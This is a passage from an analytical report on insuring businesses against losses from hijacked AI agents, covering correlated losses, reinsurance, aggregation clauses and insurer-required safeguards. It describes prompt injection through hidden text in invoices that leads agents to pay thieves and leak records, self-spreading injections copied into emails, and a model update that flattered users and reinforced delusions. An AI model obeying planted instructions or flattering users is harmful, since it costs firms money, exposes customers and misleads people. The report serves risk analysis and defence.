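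The invoice firm's $5 million limit serves a similar purpose on a small scale, so the cap doesn't invalidate the comparison. A bigger difference is that hijacks involve a thief, who looks for another weakness after engineers fix one. The nuclear precedent therefore supports using tests to price an agent's accidental failures more than it supports using them to price hijacks.

Insurers can also correct a bad price at renewal, because they usually sell cyber policies for a year at a time. They raised cyber premiums after ransomware losses surged in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues add that developers learn from agents in use within about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants, so insurers may also learn faster. But attackers can change a malicious text in minutes, and an insurer that sets its premiums too low has to stay solvent through the year in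 which it discovers the mistake.

Romanosky is more cautious about measurement than the report he co-wrote. In *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, Romanosky (2022) told a US Labor Department advisory council that after 20 years, security professionals still couldn't measure cyber risk effectively, and that insurers didn't know which controls reduced it most. He suggested combining data from insurance applications and claims to find out. In August 2026 he told Reuters, in the report Claims Journal carried, that the AI industry was still discovering how autonomous models work and which security controls they need.

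His 2022 presentation also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a red-team score determines the premium, vendors have a reason to train their agents on the tests that produce the score. The scores would then improve faster than the agents' resistance to new attacks. An insurer can reduce this problem by changing the tests often and keeping some of them secret, but scores are then harder to compare from year to year.

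Competition also biases premiums downward. If ten insurers estimate the same firm's risk, the one with the lowest estimate will probably offer the lowest price and win the business. Even if the ten estimates are right on average, the insurer that sells the policy has probably underestimated the risk, which economists call the winner's curse. The effect is larger when estimates vary widely, as they do here.

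An insurer can reduce its losses from a wrong estimate of the success rate by limiting the damage a hijack can do. Suppose it requires the daily limit of 200 customer records described earlier, which reduces the cost of a one-day leak to $3,000. The insured loss from a hijack falls from $790,000 to $193,000. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent the premium is then about $15,000, and at 5 per cent it is about $148,000 instead of $608,000. If the bank also blocks every payment to a new account until a person has checked it with the supplier, and the check works, only the $3,000 leak remains. This is below the $50,000 retention, so the insurer would pay nothing for such a hijack, whatever the success rate.

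## How insurers cap losses that strike many customers at once

An insurer can charge each firm the right premium and still be ruined if many of them lose money for the same reason. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many customers at once.

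### Why a bigger pool doesn't help

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies like the invoice firm's, each with an expected 0.05 losses a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 7. At $790,000 per claim, the total averages $39.5 million a year and falls between $28 million and $51 million in about 19 years out of 20. The insurer collects about $61 million in premiums, so it can pay its claims nearly every year.

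Suppose a thief finds one hidden text that works on 30 per cent of the customers. The resulting 300 claims would cost $237 million, nearly four times the year's premium. Even 77 claims would use up the premium, leaving nothing to pay the insurer's staff.

Xu and colleagues describe this problem with a simple model. In slightly simplified notation, the loss of customer *i* is

Yᵢ = (1 − Z) × Oᵢ + Z × Sᵢ

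Z is 0 in an ordinary year and 1 in a year with a shared failure, which has probability q. Oᵢ is what the customer loses in an ordinary year, and Sᵢ is what it loses in a year with a shared failure. Z has the same value for every customer, so they all switch from O to S together. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q) × (average S − average O)²

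The remaining variance depends on how uncertain the shared failure is and how much it raises the average loss. The number of customers doesn't appear in the formula, so selling more policies can't remove this part of the risk.

Suppose the shared failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and its claims replace the ordinary ones when it does. The average loss per customer is $39,500 in an ordinary year and $237,000 in a year with the shared failure. As the number of customers grows, the standard deviation of the average loss falls towards about $27,700 per customer but not below it. Without the shared failure, it would be about $5,400 with 1,000 customers and $540 with 100,000.

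The shared failure adds only $3,950 per policy per year to the average cost, but being able to pay when it happens costs much more. If $39.5 million of the premium is available for claims, the insurer needs another $197.5 million of capital. If investors want a 10 per cent return for putting that money at risk, the capital would cost $19,750 per policy per year, five times the failure's expected cost. Adding both amounts would raise the $61,000 premium to about $84,000. The cost of capital depends on the size of the worst case the insurer prepares for, so it would barely fall if the odds of the failure turned out to be 1 per cent.

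### The cyber record

Cyber insurers have worried for years about failures that hit many customers at once, and much of their evidence comes from hypothetical disasters. A 2018 Lloyd's study estimated that an outage of three to six days at a leading cloud provider would cost American businesses about $15 billion, of which insurers would pay up to about $3 billion. In 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The second estimate counts lost economic output, most of which is uninsured, so the two figures measure different things.

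The best real test came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, even though CrowdStrike withdrew it within about 80 minutes. The analytics firm Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of that. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the worldwide insured loss at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. That was about 3 to 10 per cent of a year's cyber premiums, so the market could absorb it easily.

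The low insured share of losses from the CrowdStrike outage is a poor guide to how much insurers would pay after a mass hijack. Cyber policies usually pay for an outage only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, and many large companies had high retentions. Cover for stolen payments has no waiting period. In the invoice example, insurance pays $790,000 of an $840,000 loss, or 94 per cent. The outage was also an accident that CrowdStrike had strong reasons to stop quickly, whereas a thief would try to keep the text that hijacks agents secret.

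Insurers rely heavily on reinsurers for this kind of risk. By common industry estimates, they pass on about half of their cyber premiums, far more than in most other lines. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) recently tested how well reinsurance works when several disasters happen at once. KPMG's *PRA Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) describes how insurers had to respond over three weeks in May to a simulated cyber disruption, natural catastrophes and a market downturn.

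The PRA tested 25 major insurers, including the Lloyd's market, and none fell below its required capital, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). Across all the insured events, reinsurance reduced gross losses by about 72 per cent, and no reinsurer bore more than 10 per cent of the gross losses from any one event. Gross losses from the cyber event, a ransomware attack on manufacturing, were fairly modest, but the losses left after reinsurance were within the range of those from the natural catastrophes. This suggests that reinsurance absorbed a smaller share of the cyber losses than of the losses from storms and earthquakes.

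Insurers' estimates of the cyber losses also varied widely. The insurers relied on professional judgment because they had little historical data, and several struggled to find out which technology companies their customers depended on. Hughes (2026), in *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps*, likewise reports weaknesses in insurers' cyber data. An insurer that doesn't know which customers use the same cloud provider is unlikely to know which ones use the same model in their payment agents.

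### The tools and what they give up

Trout and colleagues say that insurers currently limit AI losses that strike many customers at once by using exclusions and policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars, an approach they call "blunt (but effective)". The table shows how several tools would work if the same text hijacked agents at 300 of the 1,000 invoice firms.

| Tool | Insurer's cost for 300 hijacks | Payout to a firm hijacked alone | Payout to a firm in the mass hijack |
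|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None beyond the $5 million limit | $237 million | $790,000 | $790,000 |
| $500,000 limit on every policy | $150 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $250,000 sublimit for widespread events | $75 million | $790,000 | $250,000 |
| $100 million cap shared by all firms hit | $100 million | $790,000 | $333,000 |
| Reinsurer takes half of every loss | $118.5 million | $790,000 | $790,000 |
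| Reinsurer pays up to $200 million above the first $20 million | $37 million | $790,000 | $790,000 |

Lowering policy limits is simple, but it does little to reduce the total from many medium-sized losses. Cutting the limit from $5 million to $1 million would save the insurer nothing here, because each loss is only $840,000. The limit would have to be below $840,000 to save money, and a limit that low would also leave a firm that was hijacked alone with part of its loss uninsured.

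A sublimit for widespread events leaves that firm's cover intact. But how much another firm collects then depends on how many others the thief robbed, which it can't know when it buys the policy. A firm in the mass hijack would bear $590,000 of its own loss. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing going further and excluding cases where a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations, Claims Journal reported in August.

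Most policies have an annual aggregate limit, which caps what one customer can collect in a year but not what 300 customers can collect together. A cap shared across customers would limit the insurer's total payout to $100 million, but the insurer would have to count the victims before it could work out each firm's share. If another 100 firms came forward, each payout would fall from $333,000 to $250,000, so the insurer would probably hold back part of every payment for months.

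Of the two reinsurance contracts in the table, excess of loss removes much more of the worst-case loss than quota share. In a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and losses. If that share is half, the insurer keeps about $30 million of premium and pays $118.5 million of claims, so the loss is still nearly four times the premium. An excess-of-loss contract pays only when an event costs more than an agreed amount. The insurer gives up part of its premium every year for protection it may never use, and it also depends on the reinsurer's ability to pay. A reinsurer that covers 20 such insurers could face 20 large claims from the same text.

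Catastrophe bonds pass some of an insurer's losses to investors outside the insurance industry. They put up money for a few years and earn interest, but if a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. In January 2023 Beazley arranged a $45 million cyber bond that would pay out if a single event cost the insurer more than $300 million. Such bonds are small compared with the losses in the Lloyd's scenarios, and investors usually want a payout condition they can check.

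Leung and colleagues think AI catastrophe bonds haven't formed because nobody has agreed on a trigger. Investors could easily verify a provider's outage or its withdrawal of a model, but insurers' losses might not match either event. A bond that paid after a 12-hour outage would pay nothing for the 300 hijacks, since the model would keep working. A trigger based on total claims would fit the loss much better, but investors would then have to trust the insurer's count.

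Governments can provide cover when private capital runs out. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues say this froze construction and grounded aviation. Congress created a backstop in 2002, under which the government now pays 80 per cent of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible. The Treasury must first certify the event as an act of terrorism, so ordinary criminals stealing invoice payments would not trigger the backstop.

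A similar programme for AI would need its own definition of a covered event. Leung and colleagues judge that a government backstop has the most capacity for extreme losses but also the greatest moral hazard, since taxpayers would bear the worst losses. They think it is politically unlikely until a disaster happens. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of economic output. The direct damage alone would equal about six years of worldwide cyber premiums at the 2026 level, so private insurers could cover only a fraction of it.

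Before any backstop, Leung and colleagues expect companies to rely on contractual promises from model providers and to use more than one provider. They then expect groups of similar businesses to form member-owned mutual insurers. A mutual can set strict rules for its members' agents, but similar businesses are also likely to use similar agents. If all 300 hijacked firms belonged to the same mutual, they would be paying each other's losses, so the mutual would still need reinsurance.

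### What agents have in common

A thief can reach many firms through whatever their agents share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80 per cent of the model market, so at least one of them must have more than a quarter. An insurer whose customers mirror the market will have about 270 or more of its 1,000 customers on one provider's models. The 300-firm hijack is a severe scenario, because the text would have to reach and fool nearly all of those customers' agents, but it doesn't require an unusual set of customers.

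A provider's update can change how all these agents behave, even without an attack. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. The model was still running, so an outage monitor would not have detected the problem. An update that made a model slightly more likely to follow hidden instructions could raise the risk at thousands of firms at once.

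A flaw in a popular application can also affect many customers at once. EchoLeak affected Microsoft's Copilot, and researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer data from all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, according to Trout and colleagues. An application flaw can be worse for an insurer than a weakness in the model, because the affected customers also share the same tools and settings. Many agents connect to those tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a weakness in the protocol could affect more than one application. The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google are another shared dependency, because they provide about 60 per cent of the computing, storage and networking on which the agent economy runs.

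Hidden text could also spread by itself. In the invoice example, the text might instruct the agent to copy it into every email the agent sends. If a customer's agent reads one of those emails and follows the instruction, it sends the text to its own contacts.

Whether such an outbreak grows depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent infects. Suppose each hijacked agent emails 200 firms, a tenth of those firms have agents that can read and send email, and the malicious text works on 0.5 per cent of those agents. Each hijacked agent then infects 0.1 others on average, and the outbreak soon dies out. If the text works on 10 per cent of the agents, each one infects two others on average, and a single hijack grows to more than 500 after eight rounds. A rule that no agent may email more than 50 outside firms without approval would cut that average from two to 0.5, and the outbreak would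 die out.

So far, self-spreading injections have appeared only in research demonstrations. Trout and colleagues report that no attack on a weakness common to all agents has persisted or caused a major loss, and that researchers, not criminals, found most of the documented application flaws. The mass hijack is therefore a plausible combination of events that have happened separately, but no hijack on that scale is on record. That is only mildly reassuring, because agents that can make payments have only recently become numerous.

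Courts could also cause a shared loss. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped make American liability insurance nearly collapse in the 1980s. If an appeals court held that hidden text counts as unauthorised access, insurers with similar wording might suddenly have to pay many claims they had expected to refuse. Using several models or patching them quickly wouldn't protect an insurer against such a ruling.

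### What makes losses less alike

Trout and colleagues give several reasons why agents may fail together less often than market shares suggest. Each provider sells several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup is very useful in an outage, but a hijacked model appears to work normally, so nothing prompts the application to switch. Having a second model check each payment would help more, because the thief's attack would have to work on both models. But in the public competition described earlier, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

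Fast patching also helps. Developers rebuild large parts of the technology every few months, so flaws have less time to accumulate unnoticed than asbestos did. A provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. But that fix took about four months, and a thief can send invoices to 1,000 firms in an afternoon. Patching is therefore better at preventing a second mass hijack than at limiting the first. Fast updates also carry some risk. CrowdStrike's outage began with a routine update that reached millions of computers almost at once.

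Differences in permissions are more dependable, because they reduce the loss even if every model fails in the same way. Suppose 100 of the 300 hijacked firms have the original set-up and cost the insurer $790,000 each. Another 100 have a bank that blocks payments to new accounts until a person checks them, so they lose only the records and cost the insurer $550,000 each. The last 100 have that check and a limit of 200 customer records a day, which keeps their losses below the retention, so the insurer pays nothing for them. The insurer's total falls from $237 million to $134 million.

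An insurer can also limit how many customers it accepts with the same weak point. If it has no more than 100 customers on any one application, a flaw in that application costs it at most $79 million. Spreading customers evenly across model providers is much harder, since three providers dominate the market and the developers of many applications can switch models without telling the customer.

To manage this risk, insurers need to know what their customers' agents depend on. Trout and colleagues say nobody is systematically tracking how many agents rely on the same providers, tools and data sources. Regular reporting could help. Under Munich Re's aiSure, it lets the insurer notice a cluster of failures early, according to Leung and colleagues. For invoice agents, an insurer could ask each customer every month which model and applications it used, then add up the payment limits for each model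 and application.

### No stress test for hijacked agents yet

In July, Trout and colleagues were still urging modelling firms, universities and regulators to start building formal catastrophe scenarios for AI. They want each scenario to define the event, estimate the probable maximum loss and the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, and show how much capital the event would consume. They also recommend testing groups of agents together, since most red teaming examines one agent at a time. They estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures among interacting agents.

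British regulators have tested related risks, but not hijacked AI agents. The PRA's exercise in May used ransomware. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* involves disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. It has run through 2026, and the Bank plans to publish findings in summer 2027. The test should show what happens when a shared supplier stops working, but not what happens when an agent keeps working under an attacker's control.

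*Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Rees, 2026) reported in October that AI turmoil was among the options for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, citing a person familiar with the matter. Another person said the Bank had made no decision. One of the officials' concerns is that trading agents might respond to a shock in similar ways and make it worse, so that many fail together without an attacker. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance stress test before 2029, though it expects insurers to consider running similar exercises themselves.

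An insurer could make a crude worst-case estimate for hijacked agents now. It could assume that one text fools every agent running on the model its customers use most, count the affected customers whose agents can make payments, and add up their losses after retentions. The total would be too high, but it would give the insurer a ceiling to compare with its capital.

### One event or 300

Several of these tools work only if the parties agree on what counts as an event. Policies and reinsurance contracts often contain aggregation clauses, which treat related losses as a single loss. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. American courts treated them as one occurrence under some insurers' wording and two under others'.

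Suppose the same hidden text hijacks AI agents at 300 invoice firms. Each firm's policy has a $250,000 sublimit for widespread events, and the insurer's reinsurance pays up to $200 million above the first $20 million of losses from any one event. The policies and the reinsurance contract may define these events differently, so the losses could count as one widespread event under the policies but as separate events under the reinsurance, or the reverse.

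| Under the policies | Under the reinsurance | Each firm collects | Insurer pays after reinsurance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One event | One event | $250,000 | $20 million |
| One event | 300 events | $250,000 | $75 million |
| 300 events | One event | $790,000 | $37 million |
| 300 events | 300 events | $790,000 | $237 million |

The firms would argue for 300 events, because each firm would then collect another $540,000. The insurer would argue for one event under both contracts. If it lost both arguments, it would collect nothing from its reinsurer, since none of the 300 losses comes near $20 million. The insurer can avoid the worst of this by using the same definition in both contracts, provided the reinsurer agrees and courts interpret it consistently.

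Counting a loss as many events instead of one can help or hurt the buyer. For example, suppose a vendor's agent serves 300 clients, and its liability policy pays up to $5 million per event and $50 million a year, with a $50,000 retention for each event. If every client has a valid claim for $840,000, the policy pays $5 million if the claims count as one event and $50 million if they count as 300. If each claim is only $40,000, the policy still pays $5 million for one event but nothing for 300, because every claim is below the retention. The vendor has to choose how the policy defines an event before it knows which kind of loss it will suffer.

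The hijack could count as one event because one thief wrote one text, perhaps sent it on one morning, and exploited the same weakness each time. It could also count as many events, because 300 agents each read a separate invoice, and each loss depended on the firm's own permissions and on whether its staff noticed. Trout and colleagues point out that courts have traditionally considered whether losses were close together in time and place, which works poorly for digital losses. They suggest that contracts name the factor that links losses, such as a single bad dataset that causes similar false outputs.

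For planted text, each obvious choice of factor has a serious weakness:

- The same attacker: investigators may never identify the thief, and a second thief can copy the text.
- The same text: a thief can have a model reword it for every firm.
- The same period: contracts for storms often group losses within 72 hours, but text on a web page could hijack visiting agents for three months.
- The same weakness: every prompt injection exploits the failure of models to separate instructions from data, so a broad clause could turn a whole year of unrelated hijacks into one event.

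A narrower clause could group losses from attacks that exploit the same catalogued flaw within 30 days of the first loss. That would suit a flaw like EchoLeak, which has a public number and a known fix. But if instructions in an invoice persuade 300 agents to do something their permissions allow, there may be no separate flaw to catalogue. For those cases, the contract could group losses when investigators find substantially the same instructions and the same destination for the money, even if the wording differs. A thief could still defeat this test by using 300 bank accounts, but opening them is harder than rewording the instructions.

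## Whether insurers' requirements make deployers safer

An insurer can try to reduce the number of successful hijacks by asking deployers to make changes before it sells a policy and while the policy runs. Cyber insurers were expected to improve security in a similar way. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*). Officials hoped that firms would improve their security to get cover and cheaper premiums, much as homeowners install smoke detectors. Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance has done little to fulfil that hope and that AI insurance will do no better.

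### Five ways to change a customer's conduct

An insurer can refuse a customer, attach conditions to the cover, offer discounts, give advice, or monitor the customer's systems. Refusal is the bluntest option. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that for many American businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, and that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" when they exclude AI. That may be true of a contractor whose clients demand proof of insurance. It is less convincing for small firms, most of which operate online without a cyber policy. A blanket exclusion also gives a firm no reason to make its agents safer, because it applies whether or not an agent has an approval step.

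Cyber insurance policies have included security conditions almost from the start. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compares three early policies, all of which excluded losses caused by failure to back up files or take reasonable steps to maintain security. Insurers have often been reluctant to enforce such terms. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) interviewed insurers, businesses and officials for *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Several insurers said they felt unable to refuse claims or renewals even when a customer had been negligent, because of competition or to keep the relationship. The refusal of Hamilton's claim suggests that at least some insurers have since become stricter.

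Insurers can tie financial rewards to particular actions. One insurer lowered the retention for small firms if 80 per cent of their staff completed an online security course. But MacColl and colleagues found little conclusive evidence that such rewards directly improved security. Most of the rewards were for things firms already did, and a representative of an industry body said a Cyber Essentials certificate probably wouldn't change the price of insurance.

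The evidence on insurers' advice is mixed. One financial company in the RUSI interviews spent much more time on preventing data loss after an insurer raised the subject, while another said insurance would never change its practices. In a survey that MacColl and colleagues cite, 28 per cent of respondents had used the preventive services that came with a policy, and 48 per cent of those users (about 13 per cent of all respondents) said the services met their needs.

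Monitoring has the most encouraging result. Corvus, an American insurer, scanned its customers' systems for weaknesses that ransomware gangs were exploiting, and reported a 65 per cent drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. The figure is the company's own and covers a short period, and it could have been affected if a few gangs changed their targets. Without monitoring, an insurer may not learn that a customer's security has changed until the policy is renewed. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse et al., 2020) found that customers usually had no contractual duty to report such changes during the year.

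### The demand for multi-factor authentication

After the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021, insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA). *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, cites the agreement on MFA and endpoint detection as evidence that insurers can find safeguards that last. Trout and colleagues think MFA would have spread sooner and reduced the surge in ransomware if reinsurers and regulators had pushed for minimum requirements earlier.

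Insurers' demand for MFA changed what firms had to say to get cover, but its effect on losses is harder to establish. The Marsh McLennan study described earlier found a clear benefit only when firms used MFA widely. Even if MFA caused that benefit, an insurer that accepted narrower use may have gained nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff also point out that a firm can use MFA widely and still forget a few old accounts.

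Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) is more favourable. It reports that customers' own decisions contributed significantly to the size of the loss in more than 80 per cent of Allianz's claims above €1 million. The insurer believes that most of these incidents could have been prevented or contained by basic controls such as MFA, patching, backups and dividing up the network. But Allianz made this judgment after the incidents and considered the controls together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of MFA.

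Insurers also raised premiums while tightening their requirements, so either change could explain a lower loss ratio afterwards. Police disrupted two leading ransomware groups in early 2024, which may also have reduced losses. Allianz Commercial reports that large claims fell by about 30 per cent in the first half of 2025, and attributes the drop to both its customers' spending on security and the gangs' choice of targets. Michael Daum, its head of cyber claims, says attackers are moving to less protected companies, and that incident response partners work mostly with smaller and uninsured ones.

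Some of the benefit to insured firms may therefore come from shifting losses to other firms. The same could happen with agents, because a thief whose invoices fail at a careful firm can send them to the next firm with almost no extra effort. Insurers would see fewer claims even if the total amount stolen stayed the same.

### Loss ratios and the German figures

Trout and colleagues find further evidence in American loss ratios. They compare the five groups with the lowest loss ratios among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups to the five with the highest. The gap between the two averages was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, when ransomware claims surged. They conclude that better underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims.

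Selection alone can produce a gap that large. In the earlier pooling example, every firm paid $12,000. An insurer that attracts only the careful firms, with an expected loss of $4,200 each, has a loss ratio of 35 per cent, while one left with the careless firms has a ratio of 105 per cent. The gap is 70 points, although neither insurer has made any customer safer. Pricing can also produce a gap, because if two insurers have identical customers and one charges twice as much, its loss ratio is half as high.

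The gap could also have widened in 2020 without better discipline. If every insurer's claims rise by 40 per cent and premiums stay the same, a gap of 53 points grows to 74.

Chance also contributes, because each quarter contains only five insurers, and sorting them by results puts the unlucky ones in the worst group. If all 20 insurers were equally good, and luck alone gave their loss ratios a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected gap between the best and worst quarters would still be about 49 points. Knowing whether the same insurers did well every year would be more informative. Trout and colleagues point to the low loss ratios reported by Corvus and Beazley, which both help customers with security. But an insurer with that much expertise is probably also good at choosing customers.

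Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing can't explain all of the variation, and that selection, required controls and advice must also matter. Turning away a careless firm is as good for an insurer's profits as reforming it, but it improves safety only if the rejected firm then becomes more careful.

The German figures have a similar weakness. Over four years, insured firms' losses rose by around 70 per cent, while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250 per cent. Trout and colleagues describe the source as a survey of German businesses, but Allianz Commercial calls the first number "insurance industry figures" and refers to charts from Bitkom, a German trade association for digital companies. The two numbers may not measure the same kinds of loss. Insurers pay only for losses above a retention and up to a limit, whereas the wider economic cost includes many losses that nobody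 insures.

Even if the measurements matched, selection could explain the difference. Suppose an insurer starts with equal numbers of the careful and careless firms from the pooling example, so the average expected loss is $8,400. Over four years, no firm changes its security, but attacks get worse and every firm's expected loss rises by 250 per cent. Meanwhile, the insurer stops covering the careless firms. Its remaining customers now have an expected loss of $14,700 each, so the average for insured firms has risen by only 75 per cent.

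Tresa Stephens, who runs Allianz Commercial's North American cyber business, says companies that buy cyber insurance tend to be aware of risk and more willing to invest in security. That supports the explanation that insured companies are safer because careful companies are more likely to buy insurance, although Stephens also credits the insurers' services. Allianz Commercial cites a World Economic Forum survey in which only 7 per cent of highly resilient organisations said they had no cyber insurance. The survey doesn't show whether insurance made them resilient or resilient organisations were more likely to buy it.

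### The sceptics' case

Competition may stop insurers from requiring much security. MacColl and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom" during a long soft market, when insurers had more cover to sell than customers wanted. One insurer told them that cyber cover was "so cheap and so broad that there's neither carrot nor stick". Underwriters who insisted on better security lost business to rivals who didn't, and some brokers pressed for broad terms, low prices and little paperwork.

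Most of those interviews took place in 2020, before insurers had widely tightened their terms, and MacColl and colleagues already saw signs that the race was slowing. Their findings are therefore a better guide to a soft market than to cyber insurance in general. They are still relevant now because cyber premiums have been falling for four years. An insurer that demands an approval step for agents in late 2026 has to compete with others for the same customers.

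Schwarcz and Wolff argue that even well-meaning insurers lack the information to reward safety. Examining a large company's systems takes expertise and money, so most insurers base premiums on revenue and sector. A firm that improves its security therefore pays the same premium and learns that its insurer doesn't care about the improvement. This argument is too sweeping, because many of the rate schedules described earlier did adjust premiums for security, though only by small amounts. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to struggle even more, because nobody agrees on how to secure an AI system.

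That argument mainly concerns companies that develop AI models. A deployer's risk depends heavily on its agent's permissions, which are easier to examine than the model. An insurer doesn't have to understand why a model follows hidden text to know that a bank will block payments to new accounts.

A firm can also reduce its legal risk without becoming more secure against theft. The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh, whose work MacColl and colleagues cite, describes cyber insurers as "compliance managers" for businesses. Leung and colleagues credit Talesh with examining how insurers act as unofficial regulators by turning disputed risks into underwriting standards. Compliance and security can overlap, but they sometimes conflict. Trout reports that lawyers provided by insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the breached company. This may weaken a lawsuit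 against the company but leave it not knowing how the thief got in.

A more serious objection is that when insurance covers ransom payments, it may finance the crime it protects against. A gang that knows its victim is insured also has a reason to ask for more. MacColl and colleagues report criticism that insurers encouraged ransomware by helping victims pay. One critic, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said insurers were funding organised crime. MacColl and colleagues also cite figures showing that the average ransom rose from $84,116 in the last quarter of 2019 to $220,298 in the first quarter of 2021. Insurance may not have caused that rise, since gangs were also choosing richer targets and improving their methods.

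This objection applies only partly to a hijacked agent. The thief in the invoice example takes $240,000 whether or not the firm is insured, and the insurer pays the firm afterwards. If the thief then threatens to publish the 40,000 records unless the firm pays, insurance could affect both the thief's demand and the firm's response. MacColl and colleagues suggested that insurers require victims to notify the authorities before paying a ransom, as a condition of ransomware cover. An insurer could apply the same condition here.

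Trout accepts that insured firms may take more risks but argues that insurance can still reduce harm if firms had too little reason to be careful without it. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from that protection. Similarly, an insurer that covers 1,000 firms gains if one firm's agent can't pass hidden text to the other firms' agents. But the insurer doesn't have this reason to prevent harm it will never pay for. If each of a firm's 40,000 customers loses an hour because of a leak and can't sue for it, premiums won't reflect that loss.

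In theory, buying insurance can also lead a customer to invest more in protection, as *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) proves. This roughly requires the insurer to understand how losses arise better than the customer does, and the contract to encourage precautions that reduce them. Insurers have little claims history for hijacked agents, so they may not meet the first condition yet. They could come closer by comparing test results across many customers, which no single deployer can do.

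### A discount that is too small

Suppose the invoice firm can have a person approve every payment to a new account and every email that contains customer records. There are 1,000 such cases a year, and each takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, so this step costs $20,000 a year. It cuts the expected number of losses from 0.05 to 0.005 a year. At $840,000 per loss, that saves $37,800 a year in expected losses, so an uninsured firm that knew these numbers would adopt the step.

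An insured firm gets only part of that saving, because the insurer pays everything above the $50,000 retention. The firm's expected spending on retentions falls by $2,250. If the insurer also offers a 25 per cent discount on the premium of about $61,000, the firm saves another $15,200. The total saving of about $17,400 is less than $20,000, so the firm declines.

| Yearly cost to the firm | No approval step | Step with a 25% discount | Step with a fully risk-based premium |
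|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approval step | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Premium | $60,769 | $45,577 | $6,077 |
| Expected retention | $2,500 | $250 | $250 |
| Total | $63,269 | $65,827 | $26,327 |

If the premium fully reflected the lower risk, it would fall by about $54,700 and the firm would accept. The premium would fall by more than expected losses because the earlier formula sets the insurer's costs and profit at a fixed share of the premium. Even if those stayed the same in dollars, the premium would fall by about $35,600, still enough for the firm to accept.

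The firm would also accept a discount of about 30 per cent, which is more than cyber insurers usually offer but within the range nuclear insurers have used. Alternatively, the insurer could keep the 25 per cent discount and raise the retention to $150,000. The firm would then bear just enough of each loss to make the step worth its cost, though a small firm might struggle to pay $150,000 after a hijack.

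Making an approval step compulsory doesn't solve the problem if a rival insurer doesn't require one. Even if the stricter insurer gave a 25 per cent discount, the firm would save about $2,600 a year by switching to a rival that charged the full $60,769 and didn't require the step. The stricter insurer will lose the customer unless its price reflects the lower risk.

A large discount also gives the firm more reason to lie about its security. In *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), Panda, Woods and colleagues used game theory to model customers who misreport their security and insurers who decide whether to investigate after a claim. Writing before the disputes with International Control Services and Hamilton, they knew of only one case in which an insurer had refused cyber cover because a customer hadn't followed promised security practices. This suggested to them that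 most insurers never checked.

The invoice example shows roughly how much checking would deter a firm from lying. Suppose the firm gets the low premium for promising the approval step but could secretly leave it out. Omitting the step saves $20,000 and adds $2,250 in expected retentions. If the insurer discovers the lie after a loss, the firm also loses a $790,000 payout. With 0.05 losses a year, the firm gains by lying unless the insurer would catch and refuse about 45 per cent of such claims. Checking every large claim would make honesty cheaper, provided the investigation reliably revealed whether the step was in place.

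### What to require of an agent

An insurer choosing requirements for the invoice agent has to consider whether each one prevents losses, whether the agent remains useful, and whether the insurer can check compliance.

| Requirement | What it stops | Cost in usefulness | Whether an insurer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of two | Both losses, if the rule counts payments properly | High for an agent meant to do the whole job | Yes, from its permissions, until they change |
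| Least privilege | Much of the records leak | Low once the firm has set it up | Partly, because someone must judge what the agent needs |
| Human approval | Most of both losses, if reviewers pay attention | Moderate: delays and staff time | Yes, if the bank and email system enforce it |
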